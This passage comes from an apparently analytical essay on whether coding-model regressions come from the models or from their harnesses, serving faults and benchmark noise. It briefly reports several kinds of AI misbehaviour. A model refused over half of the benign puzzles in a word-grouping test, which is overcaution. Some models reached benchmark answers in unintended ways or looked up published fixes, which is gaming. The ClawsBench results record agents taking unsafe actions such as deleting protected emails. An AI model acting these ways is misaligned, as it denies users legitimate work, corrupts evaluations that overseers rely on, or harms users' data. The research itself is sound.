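In MRCR, a very long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. The test needs no coding harness, so an unfamiliar harness can't explain a fall of 33 points. As Mowshowitz understands it, Opus 4.6 achieved its score with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. The newer model works only with adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long to reason. Anthropic likewise reports in its card that Opus 4.6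 does better on this kind of retrieval in a mode that allows 64,000 tokens of thinking.

If Opus 4.7 scores lower because it thinks less, the drop is closer to a trade-off between thinking time and accuracy than to a capability loss. Running Opus 4.6 with much less thinking would test this, because its score should then fall towards that of Opus 4.7. Outsiders can't give Opus 4.7 the old thinking budget, because Anthropic no longer offers that setting. The distinction matters little in practice to someone who relied on Opus 4.6 to search long documents.

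Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, offered a different defence of the result, saying that Anthropic was phasing out MRCR because it stacks up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long contexts. The company had already left the test out of its card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so this wasn't just an excuse for a bad score. But his argument is about whether the ability matters, not why the score dropped. The ability is also probably of some use to programmers, because a long coding session tends to contain many nearly identical versions of the same file.

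The drop on BrowseComp is much smaller. Anthropic's corrected system card for Opus 4.6, the older model, lowers its score from 83.97% to 83.73%, after an improved check found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. If three answers are worth 0.24 points, the test has about 1,250 questions, and the gap of 4.4 points between the two models is nearly three standard errors, so neither chance nor the correction is a good explanation. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 gains more from extra computation on each question, which again suggests a difference in thinking but doesn't rule out other causes.

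Refusals complicated some outside tests of Opus 4.7. Lech Mazur, a benchmark author whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that the model refused more than half the puzzles in a word-grouping test, which sharply lowered its score. On the puzzles it answered, it scored 90.9%, still below the 94.7% of Opus 4.6. In a story-writing test, it refused 13% of the prompts and did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the rest. Counting refusals as failures measures what a user gets, while excluding them comes closer to measuring ability, although the puzzles a model answers may be easier or harder than those it refuses. In another of Mazur's tests, on finding the theme that examples share, the score fell from 80.6 to 72.8, a drop that neither refusals nor an unfamiliar coding harness can explain.

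### Faults in serving and in Claude Code

Anthropic's postmortems of September 2025 and April 2026 describe declines that users noticed although the models' weights hadn't changed.

In one of the 2025 faults, a model could calculate correctly and still produce the wrong text. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one of the most likely. Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. On Google's TPU chips, a compiler bug sometimes made this method discard the most probable token. Anthropic found that the error depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

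The company's evaluations missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged model can still finish the task. User reports were also confusing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, but the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request was misrouted was likely to have follow-ups sent to the wrong servers too. Two people using the same model and harness at the same time could therefore have accurately reported very different experiences.

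In spring 2026, the problems came from Claude Code itself. Besides lowering the default effort and limiting the text between tool calls, Anthropic introduced a bug on 26 March. Claude Code was meant to clear old thinking from the history once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Removing thinking from the history had seemed to reduce the errors in Pi, though with a different model, so the same change may help one behaviour and harm another.

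Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison had 11 of them open when he wrote about the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Tests that use only fresh sessions would have missed this bug.

The first public explanation differed from the final one. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny had responded to the complaints by pointing to adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 in February, and to the lower default effort. The postmortem, published nine days later, also lists the lower default effort, along with the thinking bug and the limit on text, but doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

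Several weeks of testing had shown no problem with the text limit. Anthropic later found its effect by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. This explanation is much better supported than the ones for o3 and MRCR because Anthropic changed only the suspected cause and measured the result. Users could have checked more simply by running the same model in a third-party harness. It should have shown no decline there, because the faults did not affect Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs call the model.

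Some faults affect only one route to a model. In *Deterministic editToolCall JSON parse failure on cursor-agent*, dmitry_afk (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor, reported that edit calls from Opus 4.7 always failed when Amazon's cloud service Bedrock supplied the model and always worked when Google's Vertex did. The prompt template, the code and the version of Cursor were the same with both services. The failed calls lacked a comma between the file path and the new contents of the file. Retrying didn't help, because Cursor returned the session to its last valid state and the same broken call came back.

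The user compared six sessions. The route never changed within a session, so each session counts as one observation, however many edits it contained. If three had failed and three had worked, a perfect match with the route would occur by chance one time in 20. The user couldn't choose the route and hadn't kept the request numbers that Cursor's staff asked for, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

If Ronacher is right that Claude writes simple text arguments directly and not as JSON, the model never had to write the missing comma between the path and the contents, and the error came from the software that assembled the call.

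### Harness updates with a fixed model

Harnesses change far more often than models do. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted about ten releases a week for Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness, and twelve for Codex. To measure what such updates do, they tested one openly available model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code. They ran the model on their own server so that no outside company could change it during the study. The model attempted the same 50 bug-fixing tasks twice in each release, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

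The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant trend, and the best result came from one of the earliest releases. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

Most changes of a few points from one release to the next could well be noise. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the two runs of each release agreed closely enough to rule out chance as the source of the ups and downs, but this is too strong, because the two runs had different outcomes on 12.3% of the tasks. A task that the model solves with probability *p* has a chance of 2*p*(1 − *p*) of coming out differently in two runs, so the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.06. Over 100 attempts, that gives each release's score a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. With that error, 35 identical releases would typically show a gap of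 about 10 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 16 points, so some releases probably did differ.

The harness updates had clearer effects on how the model worked. Depending on the release, it produced a patch for between 52% and 94% of the tasks. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, published a day apart, the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%, but token use rose by 52% and average tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results reached the model, and both changes had passed all the project's automated tests. A user whose harness updated automatically would have found the model slower and more expensive, with no on-screen sign that the harness was the cause.

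The study also stopped every attempt after ten minutes. Releases that led the model to take more steps may therefore have failed some tasks because time ran out, and the extra steps might have helped under a longer limit.

A fair comparison of two models requires running each several times in the same release of the harness. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 three times each in Claude Code on 45 hard tasks. Opus 5 solved 36, 35 and 35 tasks, and Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36. The averages differ by one task, which is no more than the variation between runs of the same model, and the two models ran in different releases of Claude Code. An average drop of one task would therefore have been no evidence of a regression.

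### Logs from ordinary use

Benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks, whereas the error in Pi occurred only in a long session with a particular history. Logs of everyday work contain many such sessions. Christie (2026), in *Opus 4.5 → 4.6*, analysed 2,837 tasks from one person's use of Claude Code, 1,900 with Opus 4.5 and 937 with Opus 4.6. Of 529 statistical tests, 141 remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and 21 of those covered the whole dataset.

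Most of the differences are in how the models worked. Opus 4.6 made 12.9 tool calls per task, compared with 8.9 for Opus 4.5, and used Claude Code's planning mode on 12.3% of tasks, compared with 1.8%. It rewrote its own edits less often (11.6% against 18.2%) and had a lower failure rate (5.4% against 12.0%). A pass rate would have captured only the difference in failure rate. Logs can also show regressions that a pass rate would miss, such as a new model solving as many problems as before but needing more corrections from the user.

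The logs can't show that the model caused the differences. The data for Opus 4.5 cover 70 days and those for Opus 4.6 only 13, so one project or two good weeks could have skewed all the later results. The mix of work also changed, with bug fixes falling from 10.8% to 6.5% of tasks. As the new model handled larger jobs reliably, the user gave it more of them and interrupted less. Christie acknowledges these problems and that Opus 4.6 helped to write most of the analysis scripts, and asks readers to treat the findings as anecdotal.

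Default settings could also explain the largest difference in the full dataset. Opus 4.5 used extended thinking on 75% of requests. Opus 4.6 used it on only 59%, but reasoned for longer when it did. Adaptive thinking, which was introduced with Opus 4.6, would produce the same pattern. The logs record the model and its settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

Christie sorts the tasks by complexity to compare similar ones. Opus 4.6 then appears 13–37% cheaper on trivial, simple and moderate tasks, although it cost about 5% more per task overall. But the sorting relies on the number of tool calls, files touched and lines changed, all of which depend on the model. If Opus 4.6 makes more calls for the same request, that request can move up a class. The lower classes then lose some of their most expensive tasks, so Opus 4.6 looks cheaper in them even if no request has become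 cheaper.

Replaying logged sessions through both models, with the same settings and harness release, would avoid most of these problems. Ronacher did much the same with a single user's transcript, but a few hundred logged sessions would give an estimate of how often an error occurs in one person's ordinary work. The sample should include sessions started by each model, because a model continuing its predecessor's work follows a history it might not have produced itself.

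## The same models compared in several harnesses

When a newer model scores lower than its predecessor in one harness, running both models in a second harness helps show whether the newer one has lost an ability or works poorly with the first harness.

### Four error rates

The version-by-harness interaction, the change between versions in one harness minus the change in another, can be calculated from error rates as well as from scores. Suppose a tester counts invalid edit calls in a native harness *A* and a third-party harness *B*, and the older model gets 1% of its calls wrong in both. The newer model might then produce either of these results:

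| | Native harness *A* | Third-party harness *B* | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1% | 1% | |
| Newer model, if the fault is confined to *B* | 1% | 20% | −19 points |
| Newer model, if the fault is in both | 15% | 20% | −5 points |

If the newer model's error rate stays at 1% in *A* and rises to 20% in *B*, the whole increase depends on the harness, which suggests adaptation. If it rises to 15% in *A* and 20% in *B*, errors are up by at least 14 points in both harnesses, so most of the increase is a general loss. Adaptation may account for the other 5 points in *B*.

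The test works only if both counts come from the model's raw output. Claude Code discards stray keys, so counting them afterwards would make a general fault look confined to Pi.

An interaction is also noisier than a simple difference because it combines four measured rates. With 100 edits for each combination of model and harness, the −19 points in the table would have a standard error of about 4 points, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The −5 points would have a standard error of 5.5, and the tester would need about 500 edits per combination to distinguish them from zero.

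The answer can also depend on the scale. Suppose the older model fails on 1% of calls in *A* and 10% in *B*, and the newer one on 5% and 20%. The newer model's failure rate is 4 percentage points higher in *A* and 10 points higher in *B*, so the problem seems to lie mainly in *B*. But it seems to lie mainly in *A* if we compare the odds of failure (failures divided by successes), which rise from 1:99 to 5:95 in *A*, a factor of 5.2, and from 10:90 to 20:80 in *B*, a factor of 2.25.

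Both calculations are correct. Percentage points measure the effect on users, as extra failed calls per hundred, while odds are better for investigating the cause. A model chooses each token by scoring every candidate, and adding a fixed amount to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by a fixed factor, whatever they were before. If training raised the score of a comma where a closing brace belongs by the same amount in every harness, the odds of that mistake would rise by the same factor in each, but the rise in percentage points would be largest where the mistake was already common.

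If the newer model improves in one harness and gets worse or stays level in the other, the choice of scale can't reverse the sign of the interaction, because any sensible scale preserves the direction of each change.

### CORE-Bench in late 2025

The closest real example of such a split comes from CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce specific results. Kapoor, who had argued alongside Narayanan that GPT-4 was not declining, works on the leaderboard that hosts the benchmark. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, described how another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, ran Claude models on the benchmark in Claude Code. Until then, the leaderboard team had used CORE-Agent, a harness it had built for the benchmark to compare models on equal terms.

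The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists scores on 45 tasks for both Opus versions in three harnesses. All of them come from single runs:

| Harness | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| CORE-Agent, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 42.2% | 42.2% | 0 |
| HAL Generalist Agent, a general-purpose harness | 35.6% | 33.3% | −2.2 |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

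Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, and far above it in Claude Code. These figures don't establish a regression. The drop in CORE-Agent is four tasks, or 8.9 points with a standard error of about 10, and it disappears when both models are allowed to reason. Opus 4.1 itself solved four fewer tasks with reasoning than without it, either because reasoning had a strange effect or because single runs vary that much.

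The results do show that the effect of changing models depends on the harness. The newer model solved 16 more tasks than the older one in Claude Code but four fewer in CORE-Agent, a difference of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 14. With the reasoning runs, the difference is still 36 points. General capability loss can't explain this pattern, because the newer model solved nearly twice as many tasks as the older one in Claude Code.

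Kapoor offered two explanations, neither of which the team had tested. The Claude 4.5 models might be much better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. In Kapoor's figures for the smaller Sonnet models, the score rose from 33% with Sonnet 4 to 44% with Sonnet 4.5 in CORE-Agent, and from 47% to 62% in Claude Code. The gain was only 4 points, or two tasks, larger in Claude Code. If Anthropic had tuned the whole 4.5 series to Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 should have shown an effect similar to Opus 4.5's. The instructions explanation fits these results better, since Sonnet 4.5 was the weaker of the two new models and may still have benefited from the help.

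An interaction between model and harness doesn't show which of the two was adapted to the other. Training may have adapted Opus 4.5 to Claude Code, but CORE-Agent may also have suited the models that existed when its developers wrote it, when the best score on the benchmark was around 20%. A third-party harness that people have improved by watching older models fail is partly fitted to those models, so a new model can benefit less from it even if training hasn't adapted that model to another harness. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would have helped to separate these possibilities.

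The automatic grading was also faulty. It rejected some correct answers because of tiny rounding differences, and some tasks had more than one valid reading. Manual grading raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, but the leaderboard doesn't give manually corrected scores for the other runs, so only the 78% is comparable with them. Kapoor noted that many of these errors appear only when an agent is capable enough to reach the end of a task. The uncorrected scores may therefore understate the interaction between model and harness.

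### The next version reverses the pattern

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, repaired the benchmark. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15, added ten and loosened the grading, which left 39 tasks. They then ran Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, in three harnesses:

| Harness | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | +7 |
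| Claude Code | 89.7% | 92.3% | +1 |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 0 |

Opus 4.5's deficit in CORE-Agent, 36 points on the old benchmark, shrank to 8. Its successor then gained much more in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, the opposite of what would happen if the models were adapting more and more to their native harness. So Opus 4.5 was not held back in late 2025 by a lasting inability of newer Claude models to work in CORE-Agent.

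The reversal is weaker evidence than the perfect score suggests. An interaction of 15 points has a standard error of about 9 points here, and Opus 4.5 had failed only four tasks in Claude Code, so its successor couldn't have gained seven. CORE-Agent also allowed five hours per task, while Claude Code and OpenCode allowed 45 minutes. Timeouts caused five of the seven failures in Claude Code, and in two of those the model had already worked out the correct answer. Both models ran without reasoning in CORE-Agent, but only Opus 4.5 ran with it in OpenCode, which could have hidden an improvement by its successor there.

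Nadgir and colleagues also examined how the harness changed the way models worked. Some answers could be found either in the text output of the paper's code or in a figure. Opus 4.5 got 3% of its answers by looking at a figure in Claude Code, compared with 62% in CORE-Agent. Answers read from a figure were correct 93% of the time after a clean run of the code, but only about half the time when the model had given up on the original code. Opus 4.5 solved the same number of tasks in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved every task in at least one of the three harnesses, so no single failure showed that the model lacked the ability.

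According to one of the paper's technical notes, GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex than in version 0.130.0, where it ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. Developers keep changing their native harnesses, presumably to suit their latest models. A tester who compared GPT-5.1 with a newer GPT model in version 0.130.0 would have overestimated the newer model's improvement, because part of the gap came from GPT-5.1 doing worse after the update.

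Third-party harnesses can instead favour older models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped support for a setting that many harnesses relied on, so harness developers had to change their code before they could test the new models. An unchanged harness would have worked with the older model and failed with the newer one. That would have been a large interaction between model and harness, unrelated to what either model had learned.

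### Two DeepSeek versions in three harnesses

A grid with an older sibling and repeated runs is rare, but Liu and Han published most of one. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. They treated the two versions as separate models and did not calculate the interaction, but their results allow it. Each number is the tasks solved in one run, out of 45:

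| Harness | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21, 23 | 24, 23 | +1.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 21, 20 | −1.5 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27, 27 | +8 |

A user of OpenCode would have found the new version much better, and a user of mini-SWE-agent would have found it no better or slightly worse. The new version's gain over the older model was 9.5 tasks, or 21 points, larger in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Across the study, two runs of the same model in the same harness typically disagreed on about six of these 45 tasks, so the difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of about 2.5 tasks. Rerun noise alone therefore gives the 9.5-task gap a standard error of about 3 tasks, and the gap is just over three times that. The estimate is probably too high, because it comes from the pair of harnesses that differed most, and the older model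 ran only once in each.

The drop of 1.5 tasks in mini-SWE-agent is well within the noise, so this is another interaction between model and harness without an established regression. The interaction may also be specific to hard problems. On a larger set of about 445 easier tasks, V4.1-Flash's scores in the same two harnesses were within 2 points of each other, but V4-Flash was not tested on that set.

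DeepSeek made none of the three harnesses, so the interaction can't be due to a better fit with a native harness. Liu and Han also tested V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own command-line harness, where it solved 21 tasks, about as many as in the other harnesses. They did not report a result for V4.1-Flash there, so we can't tell whether the new version had become better suited to its developer's harness.

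### Do models do best in their native harness?

The interaction can be rearranged. The amount by which the newer model gains more in its native harness than in another is the same number as the growth in its native advantage:

(newer in native − newer in other) − (older in native − older in other)

A current model's advantage in its native harness is therefore not enough to show adaptation between versions, because the older model's advantage may have been just as large. A model with no advantage today may also have adapted a great deal if its predecessor did worse in the native harness, as Opus 4.1 did in Claude Code. Most studies of finished models measure only the newer model's advantage, but they can still show whether the native harness gives a reliable one.

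Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and both models in four other harnesses: Pi, OpenHands, DeepSeek's harness and one assembled from a framework called openJiuwen. The tasks came from three benchmarks, for general terminal use (TUA-Bench), professional work (ALE-CLI) and hard command-line problems (Terminal-Bench 4):

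| Benchmark | Opus 5 in Claude Code | Opus 5 in its best other harness | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in its best other harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 65.4 (openJiuwen) | 63.7 | 66.4 (openJiuwen) |
| ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 53.1 (OpenHands) | 56.3 | 58.5 (Pi) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 57.1 (OpenHands) | 55.6 | 60.3 (Pi) |

The native harness came first in two of six comparisons. But each comparison set it against the best of four other harnesses, which favours the others because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Compared with the average of the other harnesses, Claude Code was ahead by 7, 5 and 8 points on the three benchmarks, while Codex ranged from 1 point behind to 2 points ahead. Opus 5's best-known loss in this table, on Terminal-Bench 4, was by 31 tasks to 36 out of 63, with one counted run per task, and that gap is smaller than its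 standard error.

Claude Code's lead over the average could come from Claude's adaptation to it or from the quality of the harness. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because only Claude ran in Claude Code and only GPT ran in Codex. If GPT had also had a 7-point lead in Claude Code, the cause would be the harness rather than its pairing with Claude.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, avoided that problem by running ten models in each of seven harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 274 office and programming tasks. To measure how well a pairing fits, they subtracted what the model and the harness each contribute on average:

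*I*(*m*, *h*) = *Q*(*m*, *h*) − *Q*(*m*) − *Q*(*h*) + *Q*

*Q*(*m*, *h*) is the mean score of model *m* in harness *h*, *Q*(*m*) is the model's average over all harnesses, *Q*(*h*) is the harness's average over all models, and *Q* is the overall average. A positive *I* means that the model scores higher in that harness than expected from their separate averages. If the grid includes an older and a newer version of a model, the difference between their *I* values can be calculated in each of two harnesses. Subtracting one difference from the other gives exactly the version-by-harness interaction, because all the averages cancel.

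The published means give the three GPT-5.6 models in this grid (Sol, Terra and Luna) small negative values in Codex, between −1.4 and −2.1 points, whereas adaptation to Codex should have made the values positive. Codex ranked fifth or sixth of the seven harnesses for each model. On a further 26 tasks involving images and other media, it ranked first for two of the three, but that is too few tasks to show much. With one run per task, differences of 1 or 2 points don't show that Codex is a bad match for GPT, but they are evidence against a large advantage on this kind of work.

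*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could rewrite another agent's harness so that the agent scored higher. Five models attempted this for four kinds of task, three times each, in their native harness, in OpenCode and in mini-SWE-agent. The native harness produced the larger average gain in 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and in 6 of 20 with mini-SWE-agent, with two ties. The results varied more by task than by developer. When the agent's task was research in a fixed set of documents, all five models did worse in their native harness than in mini-SWE-agent. When it was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, four of the five did better in their native harness.

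*PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents have to train another language model within a time limit, found a clearer lead for native harnesses, which did better than OpenCode with the same model. But a good harness did not guarantee a good score. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1%, while Qwen3 Max, from another developer, scored only 7.4%, with many of its runs ending early and leaving no valid model.

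Even within a single study, a model can do better with one part of its developer's software and worse with another. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their context grows, found that Opus 4.5 did worse in Anthropic's own agent framework than without it. The framework encouraged the model to split the work among many subagents, but it did this badly in an unfamiliar environment and filled its context with irrelevant material. Opus 4.5 did benefit from Anthropic's version of a technique in which the model calls tools by writing code, scoring 49.3 with it and 40.0 with the benchmark's own version. *LOCA-bench* suggests that Anthropic's version may be closer to the one used in training. If so, a model may have adapted to part of its developer's software and gain nothing from the rest.

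For Claude models, the most precise estimate comes from Liu and Han. On 391 tasks that Opus 5.5 completed in all three of their harnesses, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the 90% intervals range from 0 to 4 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code had no lead. The agents had no internet access, which was necessary because in earlier runs 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had looked up the published fix.

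Some models have a higher pass rate in their native harness on some tasks, but the difference is often small and sometimes reversed. Several large effects in these studies have more ordinary causes. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, mostly in runs where the model's reply hit a length limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when that happens, and OpenCode did not. They also cite another team's test in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

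### What a pass rate leaves out

Newer Claude models could struggle with Pi's edit tool without much effect on their pass rates in third-party harnesses, provided the harness lets them keep retrying failed edits. If each edit call fails 20% of the time, the rate Ronacher found in one session, and retries are independent, a task with ten edits has an 89% chance of at least one failed call. But the model needs only 1.25 calls per edit on average, so the task takes two or three extra calls, and the chance that any edit fails four times in a row is under 2%.

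Real agents recover from most errors of this kind. Li and colleagues examined 192 failure signals in matched runs from OpenHands and Pi. In 133 cases, the model diagnosed the problem or applied a targeted fix, and this resolved 116 of them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an automated review of CORE-Bench logs found improper tool use in 90% of failed runs, but also in 84% of successful ones. The review counted many kinds of misuse, not only malformed calls, and relied on a language model's judgement. Even so, because misuse is so common in successful runs, its rate can vary a good deal without affecting the pass rate.

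In a further test, Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, and the number of the 45 hard tasks that Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. The model could presumably change files through the command line instead. If removing the tools makes so little difference, a fault in the edit tool of the kind Pi's users encountered could easily leave the number of solved tasks unchanged.

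Retrying doesn't help when a model repeats the same mistake. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, often sent OpenHands an edit call without the required `content` argument, then sent it again. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures, and Li and colleagues found 48 Kimi runs that ended this way. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but repeated a malformed edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before any code was written. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. Kimi also solved 18 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, compared with 7 in OpenHands, though the harnesses differ in other ways too.

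Opus 5 solved 19 of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in Pi, fewer than in any other harness, while GPT-6 Astra solved 38, more than in any other. Li and colleagues do not attribute Claude's low score to invented fields, although the results resemble Ronacher's finding on a larger scale, since the GPT models he tested also had no trouble with Pi's edit tool. They describe other weaknesses in Pi, such as a command line with no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can hold up a run until the deadline. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands. The grid also includes no older Claude model, so Opus 5's low score in Pi can't show a regression.

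Pass rates can also miss behaviour that does more harm than a wasted call. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated email, calendar, document and chat services, and counted harmful actions separately from completed tasks. In one shared harness, the five best models completed between 53% and 63% of the ordinary tasks, but their rates of unsafe actions ranged from 7% to 23%. The models that completed more tasks were not consistently safer. A new version could therefore complete as many tasks as its predecessor but take harmful actions, such as deleting protected emails, more often.

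In the same study, agents made a mistake similar to the invented keys. Without written guidance on the commands for these services, they made up subcommands, which caused more than a thousand errors. Missing documentation can't explain the extra keys in Pi, because the model had the schema in its context and added them anyway.

The small native advantages in these studies are compatible with the fault in Pi, because the studies mostly compare different models at one point in time, using a measure that can miss errors fixed by retrying, while Ronacher compared versions of one family on a specific error. Li and colleagues have released all 6,204 of their scored sessions, including 282 with Opus 5 in a version of Pi that did not yet use strict decoding by default. Counting the invented fields in those sessions would show how common the fault is outside Baudis's transcript. Only new runs with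 an older Claude model could show whether it has become more common.

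## Experiments that train models in one or several harnesses

Training experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the training harness than comparisons of finished models do, because they start from a known model and control what it learns from. But they use much smaller models than the ones people complain about, and most count solved tasks rather than malformed calls.

### How rewards could teach a harness's habits

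A common way to train coding agents is to compare a model's attempts with one another. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward, typically 1 if the finished code passes a set of hidden tests and 0 if it fails. The group-relative advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

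Training makes every token the model wrote during the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The reward doesn't depend directly on individual tool calls, so an invented field in an edit call becomes more or less likely along with the rest of the attempt.

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, and four of the attempts contain an invented field. A tolerant harness discards the field, so those attempts succeed as often as the others. A strict harness rejects the call, and if the retries use up the model's limited turns, fewer of those attempts succeed:

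| Harness | Successes with the field | Successes without it | Average advantage with the field | Average advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

In the tolerant harness, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure −1.73. These advantages add up to zero both among the attempts with the field and among those without it. In the strict harness, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. Most of the attempts with the field fail, so training makes the field rarer.

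A strict harness has this effect only if the rejected calls lead to failed attempts, not just to retries. If a strong model solves the task in all eight attempts, every advantage is zero, however clumsy its calls were. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model in the OpenHands harness and found that the share of groups whose eight attempts all had the same result rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, because the model was solving more tasks in all eight attempts. So a stronger model could get less correction for its small mistakes than a weaker one, even in a strict harness.

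A tolerant harness can therefore explain why training leaves an error uncorrected, but not why the error arises. A rare field could spread by luck, since training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, although over many tasks these chance effects should mostly cancel out. It could also spread because it accompanies something useful. A model that has learned to edit carefully might succeed more often and also add fields like `requireUnique` more often, so training would favour those fields even though the harness ignores them. This is only a guess, and it would fit some of the keys Ronacher found in Pi but hardly `cost` or `children`.

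Malformed calls can also spread even when the rewards discourage them. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on tasks that required several tool calls. The model earned a positive reward only if it completed the whole interaction, including every call. But fragments of tool-call markup began to appear in its ordinary replies. Later, most of its outputs were just the marker that opens a tool call, immediately followed by the marker that ends the turn. Hao and colleagues traced this to a sharp rise in the probability of these control tokens. They think the model kept its underlying skill, because it held up relatively well in tests that used a different format.

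Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning made training much more stable, but the resulting models did worse with unfamiliar formats. A fix for malformed calls can therefore make a model more dependent on one format.

In one of Du and colleagues' diagnostic runs, a Qwen model stopped making tool calls and wrote its shell commands as code blocks in its prose. Its average reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050. The group-relative advantage makes such a collapse hard to reverse, because once every attempt at a task fails, all the advantages are zero and the rewards provide no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another.

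None of these studies varies the harness's tolerance alone. The nearest evidence concerns the examples that a model imitates. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, checking the format of tool calls in the training sessions was particularly effective at improving the model's work in coding harnesses, and it reduced invalid calls and retries. The report gives no figures for this result, and a model that imitates bad calls learns them differently from one that is merely not penalised for them.

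### Models trained mainly in one harness

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured how far the benefits of fine-tuning carry over to other harnesses. DCAS is software that translates messages between a harness and a model, so almost any model can run in an unmodified harness. The researchers tested four models that other teams had fine-tuned, along with the two base models those teams had started from. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on sessions in OpenHands, SERA on data from a different pipeline, and Nex-N1 on a mixture of formats.

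The table shows the percentage of 500 bug-fixing tasks (SWE-bench Verified) that each model solved, with the change from its base model in brackets:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
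| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
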